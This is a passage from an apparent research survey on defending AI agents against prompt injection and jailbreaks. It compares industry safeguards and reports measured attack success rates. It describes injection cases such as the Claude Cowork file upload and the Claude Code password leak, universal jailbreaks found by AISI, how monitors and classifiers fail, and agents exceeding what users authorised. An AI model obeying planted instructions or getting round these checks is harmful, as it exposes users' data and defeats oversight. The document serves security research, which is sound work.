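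Some prototypes are too slow or expensive for a product. MELON roughly doubles the time an agent takes, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls in one test. By contrast, Anthropic estimates that Constitutional Classifiers++ would add about 1% to the cost of running a large model. Companies can also reduce the delay by running a check alongside other work. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Chrome scans each page for injections while another model plans the agent's next action.

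Other prototypes stop agents from completing many ordinary tasks. PIGuard roughly halved the share that a Gemini agent completed, and information-flow rules did the same to a GPT-4o agent that read untrusted text directly.

A defence is also software, and bugs can undo its guarantee, as the mistakes in CaMeL's interpreter showed. Companies have the same problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, an office agent that runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files). A proxy program let the machine contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs. An outsider showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's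 account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list. The long-established isolation software worked, but a component Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic now rejects requests that lack the virtual machine's own session token.

Permission systems also need rules for every tool. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a gateway that adds data labels to existing services. For each tool, a developer has to specify the structure of its output, write a Python function that carries labels from its inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy. An agent with 40 tools would need up to 120 of these pieces, and somebody has to update them when the tools change. Microsoft also suggests inferring cautious labels from the tools' existing descriptions, which saves work but presumably interrupts more harmless actions.

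### A measured trade-off in Claude Code

Anthropic has published detailed figures on false positives for Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command and file change. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone does not show that users are careless.

A later experiment gives better evidence. As Willison describes, 1,053 paid developers used the agent without knowing what behaviour the study was testing. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that only 143 developers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The developers refused only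 six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. The developers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was studying its own product, and paid developers may have had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes two things from its input: the tools' output, where a planted instruction would be, and Claude's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't. A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. A second stage reasons at length about the calls the first stage flagged.

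| Stages used | Harmless real calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block about 17, and both stages together would block fewer than one. But the full system misses more dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. When the system blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false positive usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

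In the 52 real cases, Claude did more than the user had authorised, but no attacker was involved, so the cases are weak evidence about prompt injection. Anthropic also commissioned a fixed injection test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and no attack succeeded. However, Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher then built attacks that worked in three or four out of five runs.

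### The layers that four companies describe

Microsoft (2025) divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model does. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all combine the two. The table shows the layers of defence they describe for their agents. A dash means the company's documents on these products do not mention the layer.

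| Layer | Google: Chrome | Microsoft: Copilot | OpenAI: ChatGPT | Anthropic: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | Known attacks | – | Attacks found by an automated red-teamer | Simulated web pages with injections |
| Marking outside text | Spotlighting | Spotlighting | – | – |
| Looking for injections | Classifier on every page | Prompt Shields | Automated monitors | Classifiers on outside content |
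| Checking actions | Separate model | Security check before each tool call | Check on data leaving the conversation | Classifier in auto mode |
| Limiting access | Relevant websites | File permissions, blocked image links | Sandboxed apps, restricted mode | Sandboxes and virtual machines |
| Asking the user | Purchases, messages, sign-in | Sending a drafted email | Sending out information from the conversation | Commands, outside auto mode |

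Suppose the flat-hunting agent runs in Chrome, and a listing contains an instruction to open the user's webmail and forward a bank statement. Spotlighting, training or the page classifier may stop this. If the planning model proposes to open the webmail anyway, a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares that step with the user's request and should veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the listing, so the attacker can't address it directly. A related check decides which websites are relevant to the task and limits the agent to them. Parker says Google first released a simpler version of these limits, which tracks only the sites where the agent may act, while it learns how much they hinder users.

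Google names CaMeL as a partial inspiration for the critic, and *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) repeats this. But the critic does not provide CaMeL's guarantee, which depends on the planner never reading untrusted text. Chrome's planner does read it, and the critic, which is also a model, then judges the result. If the planted text makes the agent try to send the landlord an unwise message, the critic might approve it, because the user did ask for a message to a landlord. Chrome's request for confirmation would then be the last protection.

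Google keeps the rules about links and combinations of tools for Gmail, Docs and its other office products in one central system. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that staff can block a new attack by changing a setting in that system, which is quicker than retraining a model. Google tests each improvement by running simulated attacks with and without it, but Gavish gives no success rates.

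Microsoft added one of its deterministic defences after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a flaw. An injection could make the model write an image link whose address contained the user's data. The browser would then request the image from the attacker's server and deliver the data without a click. Microsoft's fix blocks this route and similar ones, however the attacker words the injection. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft also runs a security check before every tool call by agents built in Copilot Studio (Microsoft, 2026). In July, it announced a filter that quarantines emails containing likely injections and is on by default for some business customers (Microsoft, 2026).

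OpenAI and Anthropic put more emphasis on training in their accounts of browser agents. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI retrains its Atlas browser agent on an automated attacker's successful attacks, much as with GPT-Red, and updates the agent's monitoring to match. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes reinforcement learning that rewards Claude for refusing planted instructions, along with classifiers and human red-teaming.

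Anthropic relies on isolation where training can't help. In February 2026 one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send out the employee's cloud passwords. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Training a model to obey users doesn't prevent this attack, because the instruction comes from the user. Only limits on files and network access could have stopped it reliably. Isolation can also reduce interruptions. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with no network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

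### Assuming that the agent will be deceived

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people use on each other. One email reported in 2025 was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about staff restructuring and claimed that the assistant had permission to submit an employee's details. It worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. To catch such an email, a filter has to recognise a lie, often without knowing what happened at the meeting.

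OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds that any worker can give. For agents, OpenAI looks for combinations of a source and a sink. A source gives an attacker a way to influence the agent, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. A web page is a source, and opening a link can be a sink because the link's address can contain private data. A mechanism called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but does not say how often Safe Url misses an attack.

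OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting, meant for people with more to lose, that removes many of the sinks. It turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, among other features, and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Administrators can still allow chosen apps, and each one may again let data out. A stored page could still distort an answer, which the mode is not designed to prevent.

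The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief describes much of this as becoming common practice in the industry. It divides controls among the model, the system around it, the tools, and the harness (the software that manages the agent's prompts, memory and steps). It advises against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is still maturing, and favours limits that nothing in the agent's context can override. Some developers also let agents browse without the user's passwords, or offer directories of tools they have vetted. The brief reports no success rates for these measures, and its list of open problems includes standard tests and permissions that expire after each task.

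Fixed limits can fail too. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security. Fogel described attacks that were made easier by a list of approved commands, because the list already contained every command the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

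### Information-flow control as an experiment

In July 2025 Microsoft still listed FIDES as research. By May 2026 developers could install it as part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's software for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). FIDES remains experimental, and developers have to switch it on.

One of Microsoft's examples shows how the labels prevent a leak even without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

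$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}.$$

The agent therefore can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out automatically.

The released version keeps some of the prototype's weaknesses. One untrusted item still affects the label of everything later in the run, unless the developer removes it. By default, the system now hides untrusted text from the main model, which adds a model call and leaves the agent working from summaries. Microsoft mentions this overhead but gives no measurements, and recommends ordinary tool use for agents whose worst mistake would be a wrong answer.

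Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental support to GitHub's command-line programming agent, but the agent enforces policies only for selected tools from one GitHub service. Microsoft says GitHub Agentic Workflows labels data in a similar way, but does not say how well this works.

### Models without outer layers

An open-weight model comes without the classifiers, account monitoring and tool limits that a company runs around its own service, but whoever operates the model can add them. A guard model such as Llama Guard needs only a fraction of a second per check, and permission rules work with any model because they act on its tool calls. The operator can also use linear probes, since it can read the model's activations. But these layers protect only against the operator's customers and against injected text. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will leave them out, and the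 only remaining defence is then the model's own training, which further training can weaken.

A jailbreak test published in 2026 shows how much that remaining protection varies. A safety researcher tried one universal jailbreak, largely developed in September 2025, on 23 models from seven companies. The test had 179 requests about weapons and hacking, and an answer counted as a success only if it got the highest possible score for harmful detail. Where possible, the researcher ran the requests on each model twice, once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it set to high.

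On Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, reasoning cut the jailbreak's success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% (from 178 requests to 42). On its successor, Kimi K3, the rate fell from about 20% to zero. K3's written reasoning identified the prompt as a jailbreak in at least 86% of cases, which suggests that reasoning helped the model recognise the attack. Reasoning did not help every model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it to give more detailed harmful answers.

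The zero for K3 comes from a fixed prompt, and an attack tailored to the model might do better. A person running K3 can also switch reasoning off. The jailbreak worked almost every time on every DeepSeek model tested and on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. Muse Spark 1.1, a newer Meta model, returned empty responses to 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts without reasoning and to all 179 with it, probably because Meta's outer safeguards blocked them. The two Meta models also differ in their training, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the outer safeguards alone.

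### The kinds of defence compared

The table's second column gives the most demanding test that at least one version of each defence did well on. The tests differ too much to rank the defences. The last column covers known uses by the companies discussed above.

| Defence | Strongest test passed | Main cost | Guarantee | Known production use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5–98.3% of automated jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker not used in training | Repeated for each model; some harmless requests refused | None | GPT, Gemini and Claude models |
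| Training against injections | No attack from an earlier human contest worked on GPT-5.6 | Large amounts of computation during training | None | GPT, Gemini and Claude models |
| Jailbreak classifiers and probes | No universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of paid red-teaming | Harmless requests blocked, especially in biology | None | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic services |
| Injection detectors | MELON with a defensive prompt cut static attacks on GPT-4o to 0.32% | Lost tasks, or a second run of the agent | None | Prompt Shields, Chrome, Claude |
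| Model that checks actions | Auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Extra model calls; 0.4% of harmless calls blocked | None | Chrome, Claude Code |
| Information-flow control | No policy-breaking attack succeeded against CaMeL or FIDES on AgentDojo's static tests | Lost tasks; labels and policies to write | No forbidden action, if labels, policies and software are correct | Experimental in Microsoft and GitHub tools |
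| Sandboxes and restricted modes | No attack rate published for the isolation alone | Features switched off; setup work | No access beyond the boundary, if it has no gaps | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Certified filters | Erase-and-check with Llama 2 catches at least 92% of the tested requests, whatever short ending an attacker adds | Many checks per prompt | Covers only small additions or changes to a prompt | None known |

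## Prompt injection against agents in use

Companies that sell agents now publish how often prompt injections succeed against their products. For Claude Opus 5, the published rates range from 0% to 91%, depending on what the agent was operating, who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attacker had and which safeguards were on.

### The contest behind many of the figures

Gray Swan, the security company that also tested Claude Opus 4.5, runs a public contest called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week round with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models.

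Each of the 41 scenarios puts an agent partway through ordinary work. In 18 the agent uses tools such as shopping or healthcare systems, in 15 it writes software, and in 8 it operates a computer through screenshots. The attacker writes the text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a comment in a program or an advert. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker must write a marketing email that makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

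About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. These rates count every attempt, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging, so a model with a low rate can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

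The figures are also lower because an attack counts as successful only if the model conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 concealed it in only about 24% of cases, so it presumably carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

A working injection is much more reliable than these averages suggest. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 0.5% is therefore closer to the chance that a new attempt finds a working attack than to the chance that a known attack works. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. However, the reruns used the same conversation each time, and real inboxes differ.

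Attacks that beat the most resistant models also transferred best to other models. The 44 attacks in the selection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. The most successful general strategy was to imitate the agent's own reasoning, which exploits the weakness that Ye and colleagues had measured with probes. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so this strategy's success may not carry over to agents that reason before acting.

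More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Across all the models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science test and resistance was weak and not statistically significant. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

Attackers in the contest could see the conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess both. However, they had only one piece of text to work with and could not respond to the agent's behaviour within a conversation.

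### The benchmark made from the contest

Gray Swan repeats the contest with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists one round in late 2025 and five between January and August 2026. Gray Swan selects attacks that worked on several models and replays them on newer ones. For each scenario, it then estimates the chance that at least one attempt succeeds out of 1, 10 or 15, and averages these estimates across all scenarios.

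The table combines results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, its later card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. The first set has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. The extended set has 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios in Anthropic's card, and 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's. A dash means the card's text does not give the figure.

| Model | Attack set | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
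|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | First | 0.5% | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | First | 0.2% | – | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | First | – | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | First | 3.1% | – | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extended | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extended | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Extended | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extended | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Extended | – | – | 9.2% |
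| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extended | – | – | 27.0% |

The extended set appears to be harder. At 15 attempts, the rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% for Opus 5 and from 20.0% to 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fair comparison for Astra's 8.5% is therefore Opus 5's 4.8%, not the 2.0% that Anthropic published first.

The models also ran with different safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without defences specific to prompt injection, though in the extended test they had the classifiers that block dangerous subjects. Other companies' models were the public versions, including any safeguards built into them. Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on almost the same attacks, with less protection against injections. This is reasonable evidence that Fable 5.1 resists these attacks better. But the tests replayed old attacks on new models, so they cannot show how either model would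 do against an attacker who had studied it.

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 3.6% after 10 attempts to 4.8% after 15, so an attacker who made more than 15 attempts would probably have succeeded in more scenarios.

A live contest avoids relying on old attacks. For its Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic had Gray Swan run a one-week contest in 11 new scenarios, in which people attacked current models without knowing which model they were attacking. 0.19% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, so repeating a reliable attack could not raise the rate.

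Even the two Claude models that tied overall had different weaknesses. When the models were using tools, no attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with 0.35% of attacks on Sonnet 5. In coding, 0.41% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with 0.1% on Sonnet 5.

### Rates in coding, computer use and browsing

Attack success rates can differ much more between kinds of work. VentureBeat reports that an attacker with 200 attempts never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. When the same model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

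The next table gives Anthropic's results for three later models, all with extended thinking. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. For coding and computer use, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns from earlier results, and the safeguards are probes that inspect each tool result for injections. For browsing, professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and the safeguard is auto mode, which combines those probes with the classifier that checks the agent's actions.

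| Model | Work | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Opus 4.8 | Browsing | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
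| Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5 | Browsing | 10 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1 | Computer use | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Fable 5.1 | Browsing | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

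The last four rows describe Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since upgraded (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Anthropic's coding agents had no failures with Opus 4.6 but failed in 23 of 40 scenarios with Opus 4.8, more likely because the test was harder than because the agents had become less secure. The two coding rows for Opus 5 show how much the results depend on the attacker. After Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, the attack success rate with safeguards off rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios.

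Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because the attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. But many attackers have some of the same advantages, since they can subscribe to a product and practise on their own copy. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate on Opus 5 to 18.21%, though they did not fully protect any scenario.

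The computer use row is the hardest to interpret because it covers only 14 scenarios. Safeguards apparently increased the number of scenarios in which Opus 4.8 failed from seven to eight, but a difference of one could easily be chance, and the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell.

How models compare also depends on the task. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 and the less capable Sonnet 5 had similar results in coding, where 0.45% and 0.31% of the original Shade attacks succeeded. Of the browser attacks, 29.7% succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

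### A fallback model that is easier to deceive

The rate for Fable 5.1 partly reflects another model, Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a classifier detects a request that might help with hacking. The switch protects against misuse by the user, but Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable to planted instructions than Fable 5.1.

In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against it. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The classifier may have sent the more dangerous-looking requests to Opus 4.8, so the attacks on the two models may not have been equally difficult.

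The fallback also explains why Opus 5 has two published rates for what looks like the same test. Anthropic first reported that 0.56% of Shade's coding attacks succeeded against Opus 5. The later figure of 2.68% includes fallbacks, with Opus 4.8 serving 57% of the requests. Gray Swan also found that some of its earlier runs labelled as having thinking off had it on. Correcting this error changed the published results for Claude models without thinking.

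On Gray Swan's benchmark, the fallback to Opus 4.8 did not measurably raise the attack success rate. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered, and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered directly. But in browsing tests of Fable 5.1 with safeguards off, fallback responses accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks and only about 16% of attempts. Ending the task instead of changing models would avoid this weakness but interrupt more legitimate work. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers affect one another.

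### What zero in 129 establishes

The Decoder reported in a headline that browser prompt injection may be solved, based on tests of Opus 5 with auto mode on, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. With safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 11 of those scenarios, so auto mode stopped the attacks in those 11.

With no failures in 129 scenarios, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the true failure rate per scenario. Each scenario had ten attempts, for a total of 1,290, but ten attempts at one page give less information than single attempts at ten different pages. Treating all 1,290 as independent would lower the bound to about 0.2% and overstate the result's precision.

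The zero is weaker evidence about auto mode itself, because the unprotected Opus 5 failed in only 11 scenarios, and auto mode could only prevent failures in those. If auto mode misses a share $m$ of such scenarios, the chance of missing none in 11 is $(1-m)^{11}$, which stays above 5% until $m$ reaches about 24%. Mythos 5, a weaker model, failed in 71 of the same 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them, which lowers the upper bound on $m$ to about 4%. Opus 4.8, also weaker, failed in 81 without safeguards and in one with them.

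Together, these results are good evidence that auto mode stops most attacks of this kind. They also show progress. The browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, succeeded in 98 scenarios without safeguards and in 7 with them.

The results are much weaker evidence of how auto mode would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it. For the later test with 110 scenarios, Anthropic says it took attacks from testing Opus 4.7, an older model, and applied them to newer ones. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode, but one did against Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. When Gray Swan improved its attacker in the coding tests, even models with safeguards on went from failing occasionally to failing in most scenarios, and the browser results don't rule out a similar increase.

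A rate of zero also depends on the user's settings. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, and auto mode adds the check on actions. The published rates of zero are for both together, and the browser table does not give a rate for the probes alone.

### Injections and flaws outside the tests

The tens of thousands of pages in BrowseSafe++ show that agents encounter planted instructions on the real web. The collection does not show how common these injections are or how often they work, because it includes only pages that filters had flagged.

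Tests of how often a model obeys an injection also miss flaws in the surrounding software. The image-link flaw in Microsoft's Copilot was in how the product displayed the model's answer, and the upload flaw in Claude Cowork was in its network filter. Microsoft and Anthropic fixed the flaws there.

A coding agent can fail before its model has read anything. Penligent, a security company, lists a flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536, published in October 2025) that let content in a software project run before the user had confirmed that they trusted the project. The permission layer failed, so making the model better at recognising injections would not have helped. Fixing such a flaw means changing the program so that nothing in the project runs until the user agrees.

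These flaws are consistent with the low rates in the system cards. Anthropic's browser test runs inside the Claude Cowork product, so it covers more than the bare model, but each scenario checks for one particular harmful outcome. The results would miss any route that the test's designers did not think of. A researcher's single demonstration of a flaw does not show how often attackers use it.

On this evidence, "nearly solved" reasonably describes how one company's browser agent, with its strongest safeguards on, handles a particular collection of attacks. The phrase is too strong for browser agents in general, because comparable models from other companies did considerably worse on Gray Swan's benchmark, which does not test auto mode, and the coding results show that a better attacker can quickly raise a low attack success rate. A user who gives an agent access to a mailbox and a bank account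 also has to worry more about the rare successful attack than about the average rate.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan is running a three-week contest with large prizes for attacking the complete agents that companies sell, including the software around their models. Reflection AI, which makes Beam, is sponsoring it with other AI companies. Since participants can attack the safeguards as well as the model, the results should show whether the low rates hold up when people try to get past both.

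## Jailbreak safeguards in products: independent tests and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Outsiders also test complete products for jailbreaks, with the training, classifiers and monitoring all in place. The results can have serious consequences for the company. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after learning of a single jailbreak report, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers for almost three weeks.

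### What the UK AI Security Institute tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to jailbreak models from most of the leading developers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to 2025, its red-teamers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

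AISI's testers often know much more than a real attacker would. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, variants of the models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack others separately, and it did not suspend the testers' accounts.

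AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful content in or out unchecked.

By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but it needed sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms while developing them. An attacker using an ordinary account would probably have been banned before succeeding. A successful AISI test therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not that an ordinary user could have found it.

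### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025) calls this a rough measure in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. The table shows three comparisons from the talk and the report.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
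| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row shows the best-known result, a roughly 40-fold increase in six months. A public attack broke the older system, but AISI had to invent a new attack to break the newer one. AISI credits extra layers of defence at several companies, including OpenAI's training on written policies and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

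However, AISI does not name the two systems, and the third row shows that developers can differ tenfold at the same time. If the older system came from a developer with weak safeguards and the newer one from a developer with strong ones, part of the increase reflects the difference between developers rather than six months of progress. The figures are better evidence of what the best safeguards could achieve by 2025 than of how fast the industry was improving.

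The second row shows that this achievement was narrow. Companies had built monitors specifically for biological weapons, which do nothing against other kinds of request. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block without annoying customers. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even within a protected subject.

The safeguards of open-weight models improved much less. Users can switch these safeguards off, and developers cannot fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded. AISI found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

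As in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. An attacker can even exploit a model's capability by conversing with it in a language or code that a weaker monitor cannot read. Davies concludes that improvements have come mainly from companies' investment in safeguards, and expects attacks to also become more sophisticated.

In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the hours a human expert needs to break a safeguard will be a less useful measure of its strength.

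### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Later tests focused on requests for help with hacking. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

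AISI tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the system, and AISI tried again. The testers had the exact wording of the policies, the safety monitor's reasoning, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

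OpenAI had also run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0% with the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI added further protections.

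A monitor does not have to be very accurate to cause the drop from 83% to 10%. Long tasks are easier to guard than single answers because the safeguards can interrupt any of the agent's tool calls, and one of these tasks may need hundreds. If a task takes 200 calls and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of catching each, the agent gets through the whole task with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. That would reduce the share of tasks it solves from 83% to about 11%.

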